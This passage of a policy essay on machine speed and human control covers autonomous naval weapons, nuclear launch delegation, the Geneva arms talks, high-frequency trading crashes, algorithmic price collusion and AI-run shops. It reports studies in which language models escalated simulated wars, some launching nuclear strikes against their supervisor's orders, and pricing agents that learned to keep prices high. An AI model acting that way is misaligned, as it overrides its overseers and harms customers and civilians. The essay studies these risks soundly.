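Horowitz argues that the difficulty is convincing the Soviets that the system is switched on. Suppose they value getting through the blockade at 50 and being fired on at minus 100. They should then sail if the chance of being fired on is below one in three. If they expect a human captain to fire only 5% of the time, they will sail. To be deterred, they must believe there is at least a 30% chance that the autonomous system is in charge. But the Americans would say it was on even if it wasn't, because they lose nothing by saying so and the Soviets can't see a software setting from another ship.

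The worst case is an active system that the other side thinks is a bluff. The Soviet ships sail, the machine fires, and neither government gets what it wanted. An unreliable system is nearly as bad, because it may fire on a ship that is turning back, so obeying the threat does not guarantee safety.

Several events in the real crisis would have tested such a machine. On 27 October, US destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Its crew had been out of contact with Moscow and thought they might be under attack. Some of the crew later said that the captain wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo and that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's view that an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.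 They also acknowledge that AI might decide more rationally than people.

Horowitz had raised a more general worry in *When Speed Kills* (2019). If countries expect to lose quickly once a war between automated forces begins, each has more reason to strike first in a crisis. Because people's fears create this pressure, it could cause a war even if humans kept effective control of every launch.

### What simulated crises have found

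No two heavily automated forces have fought a war, so much of the evidence comes from war games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes the game closest to Scharre's scenario. People played the governments in a future crisis in East Asia. Their forces included many autonomous systems, and they could choose how much autonomy to allow.

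The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve, much as in Horowitz's blockade. The researchers concluded that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, since a country that puts its own people at risk shows its commitment. Because this was a single exploratory game and its designers decided how the machines would behave, it can illustrate how an accident might happen but can't be used to estimate how often accidents would occur.

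Later studies had language models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight imaginary countries, each led by a copy of the same model, interacting over 14 turns. The leaders could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that all five models tested showed a statistically significant escalation early on, and that some of the jumps were sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Nuclear attacks were rare, though most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear actions.

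Those models are several generations old, but newer ones have not clearly been less prone to escalate. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, described in the same paper, tested 12 more recent models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. This failure differs from a flash war because the model disobeys orders instead of reacting too fast.

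In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or fully gave way to its opponent, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but escalated sharply in games with one, which suggests that time pressure can change how a model decides.

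*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with people to learn whether such behaviour is peculiar to machines. In the study, 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and language models simulated the same teams. The two groups often agreed on the general course, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. The models' simulated discussions also contained too little disagreement, which may make a simulated team less safe than a real one in which someone objects, as Arkhipov did.

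These results are a good reason not to let a language model command anything, but they are poor evidence of how often real crises would escalate. Models are trained on many novels and histories in which crises end in war, and they may treat a simulation as another such story. Nobody dies in the game, and the designers decide which actions are available and how the simulated world reacts. Payne's games started with a nuclear crisis. The human experts weren't facing real deaths either, so the comparison between people and models is more informative than either group's score alone.

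The language-model games also provide little evidence about the effects of machine speed, because they proceed in turns and each simulated leader can take as long as it needs. They test whether AI would make bad decisions in place of human leaders, but a flash war could happen even while humans still make every decision that reaches them. A better test would pair human leaders with automated forces, vary the time between moves, and measure how often people stop an escalation that began with a false signal.

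### Who decides to launch nuclear weapons

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Unlike the team in Critch's story about automated retaliation, he was willing to doubt the warning and had a few minutes to do so.

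The Soviet Union was also building a system called Perimeter, or the "dead hand". Once someone switched it on in a crisis, it would allow a retaliatory launch without the usual orders if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. By most accounts, a few officers in a deep bunker still had to carry out the launch. Rendall and colleagues call Perimeter a precedent for automating launch decisions, and it does show that a nuclear power was prepared to delegate a large part of such a decision.

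The dead hand was meant partly to give leaders more time. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even if he dies doesn't need to launch at the first uncertain warning. Crewed submarines that can survive a surprise attack provide the same reassurance. A country that has them gains little by launching a minute sooner, so the premise that the faster side wins is much weaker for nuclear retaliation than for missile defence.

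Rendall and colleagues expect the temptation to be greatest for weaker states that are losing ground. A country with a few missiles, all in known places, could lose them in an hour. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for a strike to be launched "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the forces' command system, although it doesn't specify whether a person or a machine would launch it. Stronger countries could feel the same fear if they came to believe that AI could find their submarines or stop all their missiles. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, but Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to fire.

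The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of those decisions. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had made no comparable public pledge by the end of 2024.

In November 2026, negotiators tried to bring Russia in. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a *South China Morning Post* report that the three countries were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. Their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. The summary of the declaration in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'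 from unprecedented summit* (2026) includes no commitment on AI, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement is broader but vaguer than the one from 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it will work. As worded, even an officer who approves 80 targets an hour could count as involved in every decision.

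In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision, which should include the warning of an attack as well as the final order to launch. But an officer who passes on an AI system's warning without being able to check it has only nominal control, and a president with six minutes and no other source can hardly check it either. Petrov's doubt was useful because it came before the warning reached anyone with the power to launch. A pledge would protect more if it specified how people must check a warning, for example by requiring confirmation from a different kind of sensor that runs on separate software.

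### The Geneva conference

The main attempt at a wider treaty has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2014, its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2023, they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and that over 70 did a year later.

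In March 2026, the Dutch chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that "we will be overtaken by technological developments" if states waited (Al-Monitor, 2026). The members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do next. Most wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. But the convention works by consensus, which gives each member a veto.

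Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text changed up to and during the final night. Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, it had become a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

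The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write the agreement, and members will then decide whether to make it legally binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", according to the legal news service Jurist. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. Drafting an agreement is progress, since the experts' earlier task was to "consider and formulate" elements of one, but any one country can still stop it from becoming law.

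The United States gave its reasons in a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards (2026) quotes in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. It argued that countries can adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratify it. It also denied that anyone has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. In an earlier submission, it had argued that humanitarian law already applies to any weapon system.

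The point about updating is serious, since a treaty that takes ten years to write may describe weapons nobody uses any more. But it applies more to detailed technical rules than to a general requirement of human control. And a country that fears its rival will automate won't be much reassured by a promise the rival can drop at any time. Whether the claim about civilians is correct depends on the weapon and the place, but even if it is, it has no bearing on escalation, because two fleets could start a war by hitting only each other's warships, without breaking any rule about civilians.

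Russia also holds that existing law is enough. Jurist reports that Russia raised procedural objections and cited a 2024 paper in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In a statement to the UN General Assembly, Russia (2025) still reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" to the convention. A country that wants to prevent binding rules has good reason to keep the discussion in a forum where it has a veto.

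Supporters could go around the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026) notes that Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of members, at least 65, call a negotiating conference open to all states. Willing countries have also written treaties outside the convention, on landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, after campaigns against those weapons. Those treaties made the weapons less acceptable even in some countries that never joined. A country that gives up landmines alone accepts only a modest military disadvantage. But if automated weapons win battles, a treaty without the United States and Russia would leave its members facing faster opponents and still under pressure to delegate decisions to machines.

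Even a treaty might not prevent a flash war. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects humans can't understand, predict or control. The patrol boats in the strait target vessels rather than people, and each boat is predictable by itself. A treaty that covered them would have to deal with how automated forces respond to one another.

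### Hotlines, distance and smaller responses

Rivals that can't agree to limit their weapons can still try to avoid accidents through confidence-building measures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that these measures work through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. They were common in the Cold War and require much less of each side than a treaty does.

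The best-known attempt to prevent escalation is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled. A hotline helps leaders only if they know there is a problem and have time to talk. In the strait, the first call to a minister came after four minutes, when the port was already under attack. If both navies had programmed their boats to wait ten minutes before each counterattack, the same 25 moves would have taken more than four hours, and a hotline could have ended the fighting early. The boats could still shoot down missiles during the wait, so they would lose some firepower but keep their defences.

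Rules for encounters could prevent the false alarm. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks. Scharre and Horowitz proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Such an agreement might require drones to signal that they are unmanned, keep a set distance from foreign ships, and turn away when warned. A navy can check compliance by watching its rival's boats, without inspecting any software, which avoids the main difficulty with verifying human sign-off. But a navy may deliberately break the rules in a crisis, when they matter most, to put pressure on its opponent.

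Marwala suggests limiting how far AI models can update themselves without human review, and requiring automated weapons to keep records like an aircraft's black box. Records can't stop a battle that lasts four minutes, but they could help both governments establish afterward that it began with an error, which matters if they are deciding whether to keep fighting. The limit on updates addresses how fast the models learn, which hotlines and distance rules do not, but a rival would find it as hard to check as any other change in software.

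One side can stop an escalation without the other's agreement. If A answers each attack with one k_A times as large, and B with one k_B times as large, every full exchange multiplies the fighting by k_A × k_B. The fighting dies out if that product is below 1. So if B's boats always answer with 1.2 times what they receive, A can stop the escalation by programming its own boats to answer with less than 0.83 times what they receive. For instance, A could let its boats defend themselves automatically but require an officer's order to attack anything else.

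A would probably lose more boats than B in the first minutes, and if the attack proved real, A would also have lost time. These losses are easier to accept when the boats carry no crew and A has other forces out of reach. They are hardest to accept for a country that could lose the war in those minutes, and that country is also the least likely to leave the decision to an officer.

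## Trading and pricing, where machine speed already decides

Exchanges log every order they receive, so their records are the best evidence of what happens when firms compete on reaction speed. As recently as the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks arranged most trades. Software now places and cancels most orders, and the change has mostly saved investors money. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) reports that trading costs fell as markets became electronic. But most of the fall came before firms were competing over millionths of a second.

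### A race for one stale price

Suppose a fund tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Its shares trade on computers in New Jersey, and futures contracts on the same index trade in Chicago. A market maker, a firm that makes money by always offering to buy and sell, is offering to sell the fund's shares at $500.02. Then the futures price jumps, and the shares are now worth $500.10.

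The news reaches New Jersey by microwave link in about four thousandths of a second. The market maker sends a message to cancel its outdated offer. At the same moment, five other firms send orders to buy at $500.02. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If one of the orders arrives before the cancellation, the firm that sent it makes eight cents a share at the market maker's expense. Otherwise, nobody trades.

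If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker loses this race five times out of six, even though it saw the news as soon as anyone else. It can cover the losses by charging every investor a little more, or it can buy faster equipment. But its rivals will buy it too, and the odds will return to what they were. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, like the delegation game.

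The race continues even after every firm is fast. Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), studied this same trade between Chicago and New York. The typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. They blamed the race on the exchanges' rule of handling orders one at a time, which guarantees that one firm wins even when all of them see the news at the same moment.

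Ordinary market data don't show who lost a trading race, because the losers' failed orders aren't recorded. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority therefore used its legal powers to obtain the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic for nine weeks in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. Aquilina and colleagues used these messages to identify about 537 races a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, or roughly one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times as long.

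Races accounted for about 22% of trading in those shares, and six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth about £2, but the researchers estimated that races are worth around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. For someone who invests £10,000, the cost is about 50 pence. Large investors have more reason to care, since ending the races would cut trading costs by about 17% on the paper's main measure.

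Better judgement gives a firm almost no advantage in these races, because everyone can see that the old price is wrong. A firm that required human sign-off on each trade would never win. Staff can still decide which programs to run and how much money to risk. Two accidents show how well this control works when something goes wrong.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the swing. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official report. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length.

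Investors were already nervous that day. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It left the selling to a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would sell about 900 in the next.

The rule looks prudent because a busy market can usually absorb more sales, but volume can also be high when there are few willing buyers. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

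Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after a large price move so that their staff could find out what was wrong. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed buyers when sellers needed them most. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

At that moment, the Chicago exchange's software automatically paused futures trading for five seconds. Prices stabilized when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Trading in individual shares stayed disorderly for longer. Accenture briefly traded at one cent, and Apple at almost $100,000.

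The crash came from how the trading systems interacted, as a flash war would, and didn't require a malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. These traders and the other firms that buy and resell within the day never held more than about 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

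Experts still disagree about what caused the 2010 flash crash. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to make it look as if many people wanted to sell. The CFTC, a US regulator, reports in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) that his orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders on the book that day, and that he admitted contributing to the order imbalance. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, judged it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, because they found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

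The five-second pause may not have ended the crash. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that one data feed had been reporting prices later and later, and that the recovery began just after the feed started to label those prices as late. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again. The researchers had every futures order, timed to the thousandth of a second, but without the trading programs they could not see why each system acted as it did.

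### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of its own software. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new program for small investors' orders that morning. It had received approval only four weeks earlier, and a broker that wasn't ready risked losing those orders to its rivals. Knight wrote new software for the program, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched the old code on. Because of a change Knight had made in 2005, the old code no longer detected when it had finished filling an order, so it kept buying and selling.

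Knight had received 212 customer orders. In 45 minutes, its system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and left the company with billions of dollars of shares it didn't want. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff at Knight saw the positions pile up as soon as the market opened, but the firm's monitoring tool did not show the limits it was supposed to enforce, raised no alarm, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as warnings. While the system went on trading, staff tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those as well.

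Knight's staff could have disconnected the system at any time, but they didn't know what was wrong or when to stop it. Wiener drew this distinction between being able to stop a machine and knowing when to do so in 1960. Some of the remedies the SEC described rely on people, such as having a second technician check the installation, but the most important is software that automatically blocks further orders once a firm reaches a limit its managers set in advance. At this speed, people can effectively control their losses only if they decide when to stop before trading starts.

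An SEC rule had required such limits since late 2011. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about the firm's compliance, and the SEC later fined the company $12 million. The loss was far larger than the fine, and within a year Knight had merged with a competitor. Because Knight bore most of the damage it caused, its rivals had a strong reason to check their own systems. In the delegation game, D was high for the side that automated and low for everyone else.

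### Halts, delays and auctions

Regulators and exchanges have tried three ways of slowing trading down.

The simplest safeguard is to stop trading. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 of that day's trades. They also agreed to halt any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They have since replaced that rule with price bands that move with the market. A separate rule stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. It took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time.

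Trading halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted individual stocks and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds when the shares inside them had stopped trading. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The markets closed early twice in the first four days, partly because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The regulator then dropped the rule.

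The length of a trading halt also matters because people need time to respond. In fifteen minutes, they can read the news, call one another and change their minds. The 2010 pause lasted five seconds, too short for people to do anything, so if it helped, it did so by giving other machines' orders time to accumulate.

A second method is a deliberate delay, or speed bump. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. During the delay, the exchange updates the prices of certain resting orders so that fast traders can't trade against them at outdated prices. The effect depends on who has to wait. In 2015, the Canadian exchange Alpha delayed most orders by a few thousandths of a second but exempted some of those that market makers post. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017)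 found that this helped fast market makers on Alpha but raised trading costs in the market as a whole.

The third method would remove the race altogether. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. Two firms whose orders arrive in the same interval would have to compete on price. *Libra* (2019) shows how this weakens a small lead. If one firm is faster by a time d and auctions take place at intervals of L, the slower firm's chance of winning is

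(L − d) / 2L,

assuming that orders in the same auction have equal chances. With continuous trading, a firm that is a thousandth of a second behind loses every time. With an auction every two thousandths of a second, it would win 25% of the time, and with one every tenth of a second, 49.5%.

Budish, Cramton and Shim also told the CFTC that such auctions should make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers could afford to offer more shares at each price. There is little direct evidence, since no major exchange had adopted the design when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reviewed it. Turquoise, a trading platform of the London Stock Exchange, runs a related auction every few seconds. In 2020, Taiwan replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the firms earning billions from the races have a strong incentive to keep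 the present system.

Holding auctions every tenth of a second could end a wasteful race for speed, but software would still make every trade because the interval is too short for a person to act.

### When shops react to each other

Pricing software brings the same kind of competition to ordinary goods. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers. Some could change their prices every hour, one changed them daily, and others changed them weekly. The faster retailers charged less for the same products and responded quickly when a slower rival changed its price.

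That can raise prices, even though it sounds good for customers. Suppose two shops sell similar medicines that cost them nothing to supply. Each sells 60 − 10p + 8r packets a day, where p is its own price in dollars and r is its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, each does best at $5.00 and earns $250 a day.

Now suppose one shop can change its price at once, while the other must keep its price for a week. The slow shop knows that if it cuts its price, its rival will cut too and win back many of the customers. It therefore gains less from a cut, and its best price rises to $6.18. The fast shop responds with $5.47. Both now earn more, about $259 for the slow shop and $299 for the fast one, because customers pay higher prices. Neither shop has agreed to anything or made a mistake. Brown and MacKay estimated that this mechanism raised prices by about 5% in the market they studied.

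This is almost the reverse of a trading race. If the slow shop caught up, both prices would return to $5.00 and the shop would earn $9 less, so it has no reason to speed up. In this example, the difference in speed harms the customers rather than the slower firm.

Software may also learn to keep prices high by punishing rivals that cut them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices, kept track of the profits and gradually favoured what had worked. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had designed them to cooperate, but they typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price in response, and then both slowly raised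 their prices again.

These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take decades for a shop that reprices once an hour. Simulations beforehand could shorten the process, but the real market may differ from the simulated one. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also notes that a competitor might be able to exploit these programs.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to a public authority. In their 2020 working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad and colleagues couldn't see which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it when a station suddenly began to change prices more often and respond to rivals faster. They found no change in profit margins where a station had no nearby competitor. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change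 if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted it, which suggests that the software learned not to compete, but the researchers couldn't inspect the programs to check this.

Pricing with language models doesn't require long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked models to set prices for competing firms and maximize long-run profit. The models soon charged more than competing firms normally would. None of the instructions mentioned collusion, but small changes in their wording changed prices a lot, and the models' written plans often included the aim of avoiding a price war. A manager could therefore unknowingly cause collusion by giving a model a harmless-looking instruction.

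But such cooperation can be fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two patient language-model agents raised prices by 22% and three by 36%, but four raised them by only 11% and five by 3%. When the researchers paired a language model with a simpler learning program of the kind Calvano and colleagues used, the two could not sustain high prices. Collusion is therefore most likely where a few sellers use similar software, and the popularity of a handful of AI models makes that more common.

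Competition law is hard to apply here because it mostly forbids agreements, not high prices that firms reach separately. Recent cases concern rivals who use the same supplier's software. In August 2025, a US appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing program. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage agreed to train its models on competing landlords' private data only if the data were at least a year old. Since January 2026, a California law has banned the use of shared pricing software as part of an agreement to restrain trade. None of these measures clearly covers separate programs that learn on their own to keep prices high.

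Governments can slow price changes directly. Since 2011, Austrian petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they may cut them at any time. But slower pricing doesn't guarantee competition. In Perth, Australia, stations must announce the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos (2019) showed in *Learning to Coordinate* that the people setting prices there still learned to raise them together, without machine speed, after BP spent years leading the way.

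### Why regulators could slow trading

Exchanges were easier to slow down than shops because a share trades in a few known places, and one national regulator has authority over all of them. Before the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange had its own way of slowing trade in a volatile share, but the other exchanges carried on trading. The head of the SEC said such differences in rules had made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. A common rule could fix that, because no exchange could then win business by refusing to stop.

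On 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes. The futures exchange in Chicago paused, but currency trading has no common venue, and most of it continued elsewhere. A later inquiry by central banks found that the pause may have worsened the fall, because traders elsewhere relied on the futures price and withdrew when it disappeared.

The third advantage was a record of who did what, though even share and futures markets have not always had a complete one. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found orders in Chicago arriving within millionths of a second of one another, which looks like racing, but the public data leave out the failed orders that would prove it. After the Flash Crash, the SEC ordered a single record of every US share order, but firms only began reporting to it in 2020. In the meantime, the regulator often needed months to explain a crash,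 although it could stop one in seconds.

So people gave up control of single trades but kept control of the market's rules, at least where they had all three advantages. That counts against the idea that delegation must spread from low-level decisions to the highest ones. Keeping control is easier because a stock market can close for 15 minutes, or overnight, without much harm. But after each halt the machines start again, because hardly anyone could now run a large exchange by hand. The races also continue, even though people have the power to change the rules and economists proposed a remedy more than a decade ago.

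### Trading systems that learn

Most of these safeguards deal with reaction speed. Many trading programs still follow rules that people wrote, but newer ones adjust their own strategies, which speeds up learning as well as reactions. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of UK financial firms said they already used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

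The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, warned in November 2024 that firms relying on the same models and data could all buy or sell at the same time. The International Monetary Fund said that year that it expected AI to make markets more efficient in normal times but that AI could make them more volatile in a crisis, and it advised exchanges to review their trading halts. These are forecasts, and neither body had seen a crash caused by AI.

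In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that a trading system could learn that it profits from turmoil and act to cause more of it, without anyone intending that. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) showed something similar on a small scale in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulations, learning programs that could not communicate traded less aggressively against one another than competitors should, and so made higher profits.

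Trading halts should still work against such systems, because a halt stops an order whatever the reason behind it. The law on manipulation may not work as well, because it can depend on intent. Sarao's orders were illegal because he placed them intending to cancel them, which he eventually admitted. If a program discovers the same trick by trial and error, the regulator will have a complete record of the orders but may find that no person intended to manipulate the market.

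## Firms that hand management to AI

Trading firms delegate decisions that suit software unusually well. A program needs only a few numbers to make a trade, and the profit or loss is clear within seconds. Managers in most companies make slower and vaguer decisions. A company that sells coffee machines, for example, must choose suppliers, hire staff and decide whether to build a factory. The table shows what the company could gain by letting AI make such decisions faster than its managers do, and what would slow the AI down.

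| Decision | What speed gains | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks, such as answering customers | Replies in seconds, at any hour | Customers who want a person, and liability for wrong answers |
| Purchasing | Quotes from hundreds of suppliers instead of three | The suppliers' own staff, and delivery times |
| Pricing | A response to a rival within minutes | Customers who resent frequent changes, and competition law |
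| Hiring | A shortlist the same day | Interviews, notice periods and discrimination law |
| Investment | A comparison of many more options | Lenders, permits and construction |
| Strategy | An early move into a new market | The years it takes to find out whether the move worked |

Liability slows some of these decisions more than others. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay him about C$800 and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Payouts that small don't justify having a person read every reply. Hiring is riskier because one program may screen candidates for many employers, so a single fault could become very expensive. In 2025, a US judge let job applicants over 40 bring a collective claim against Workday, which makes such software.

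About a decade ago, Amazon began moving forecasts, orders and prices from its retail managers to software, in a programme it called "hands off the wheel". But staff at other companies can slow a company that automates its purchasing. In a trial at Walmart, a chatbot negotiated with 89 suppliers and reached agreement with 64% of them, but the average negotiation took 11 days because people at the suppliers had to read its offers and decide. With AI on both sides, the talks might have taken minutes. Each company that automates its purchasing therefore makes automation more useful to the companies it deals with. This is one reason the automated companies in Critch's production web trade mainly with each other.

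Physical work also limits how much time a firm can save by using AI. Suppose launching a new coffee machine takes 100 days of office work on designs, contracts and approvals, then 200 days of tooling, safety tests and shipping. An AI that did the office work instantly would cut the launch from 300 days to 200. A phone app might need 90 days of office work and 10 days of outside testing, so the same AI would cut its launch from 100 days to 10. A week's wait for human approval would then matter much more for the app, because it would lengthen the launch by 70% rather than 3.5%.

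Firms rarely make strategic decisions or large investments. A retailer may change a million prices a week but build a warehouse only every few years. Its directors have time to study each warehouse, and its software has few past cases to learn from, so people are more likely to keep effective control of these decisions than of prices. But the directors judge the warehouse by forecasts of demand and costs. If software already does the purchasing and pricing, it will probably produce those forecasts too, and it may also choose which sites the board sees, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control in their model.

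### Shops run by AI

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the lunchroom of the company's San Francisco office, with help from the testing company Andon Labs. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave the AI shopkeeper a web browser, customer records and a display of what it had paid for each item. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The AI had been quick to make bad deals, so one of the most useful changes was telling it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but the prices and delivery dates were more realistic.

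Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI boss. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite its boss. Both AIs ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, which is a problem for any company that wants one AI to supervise another.

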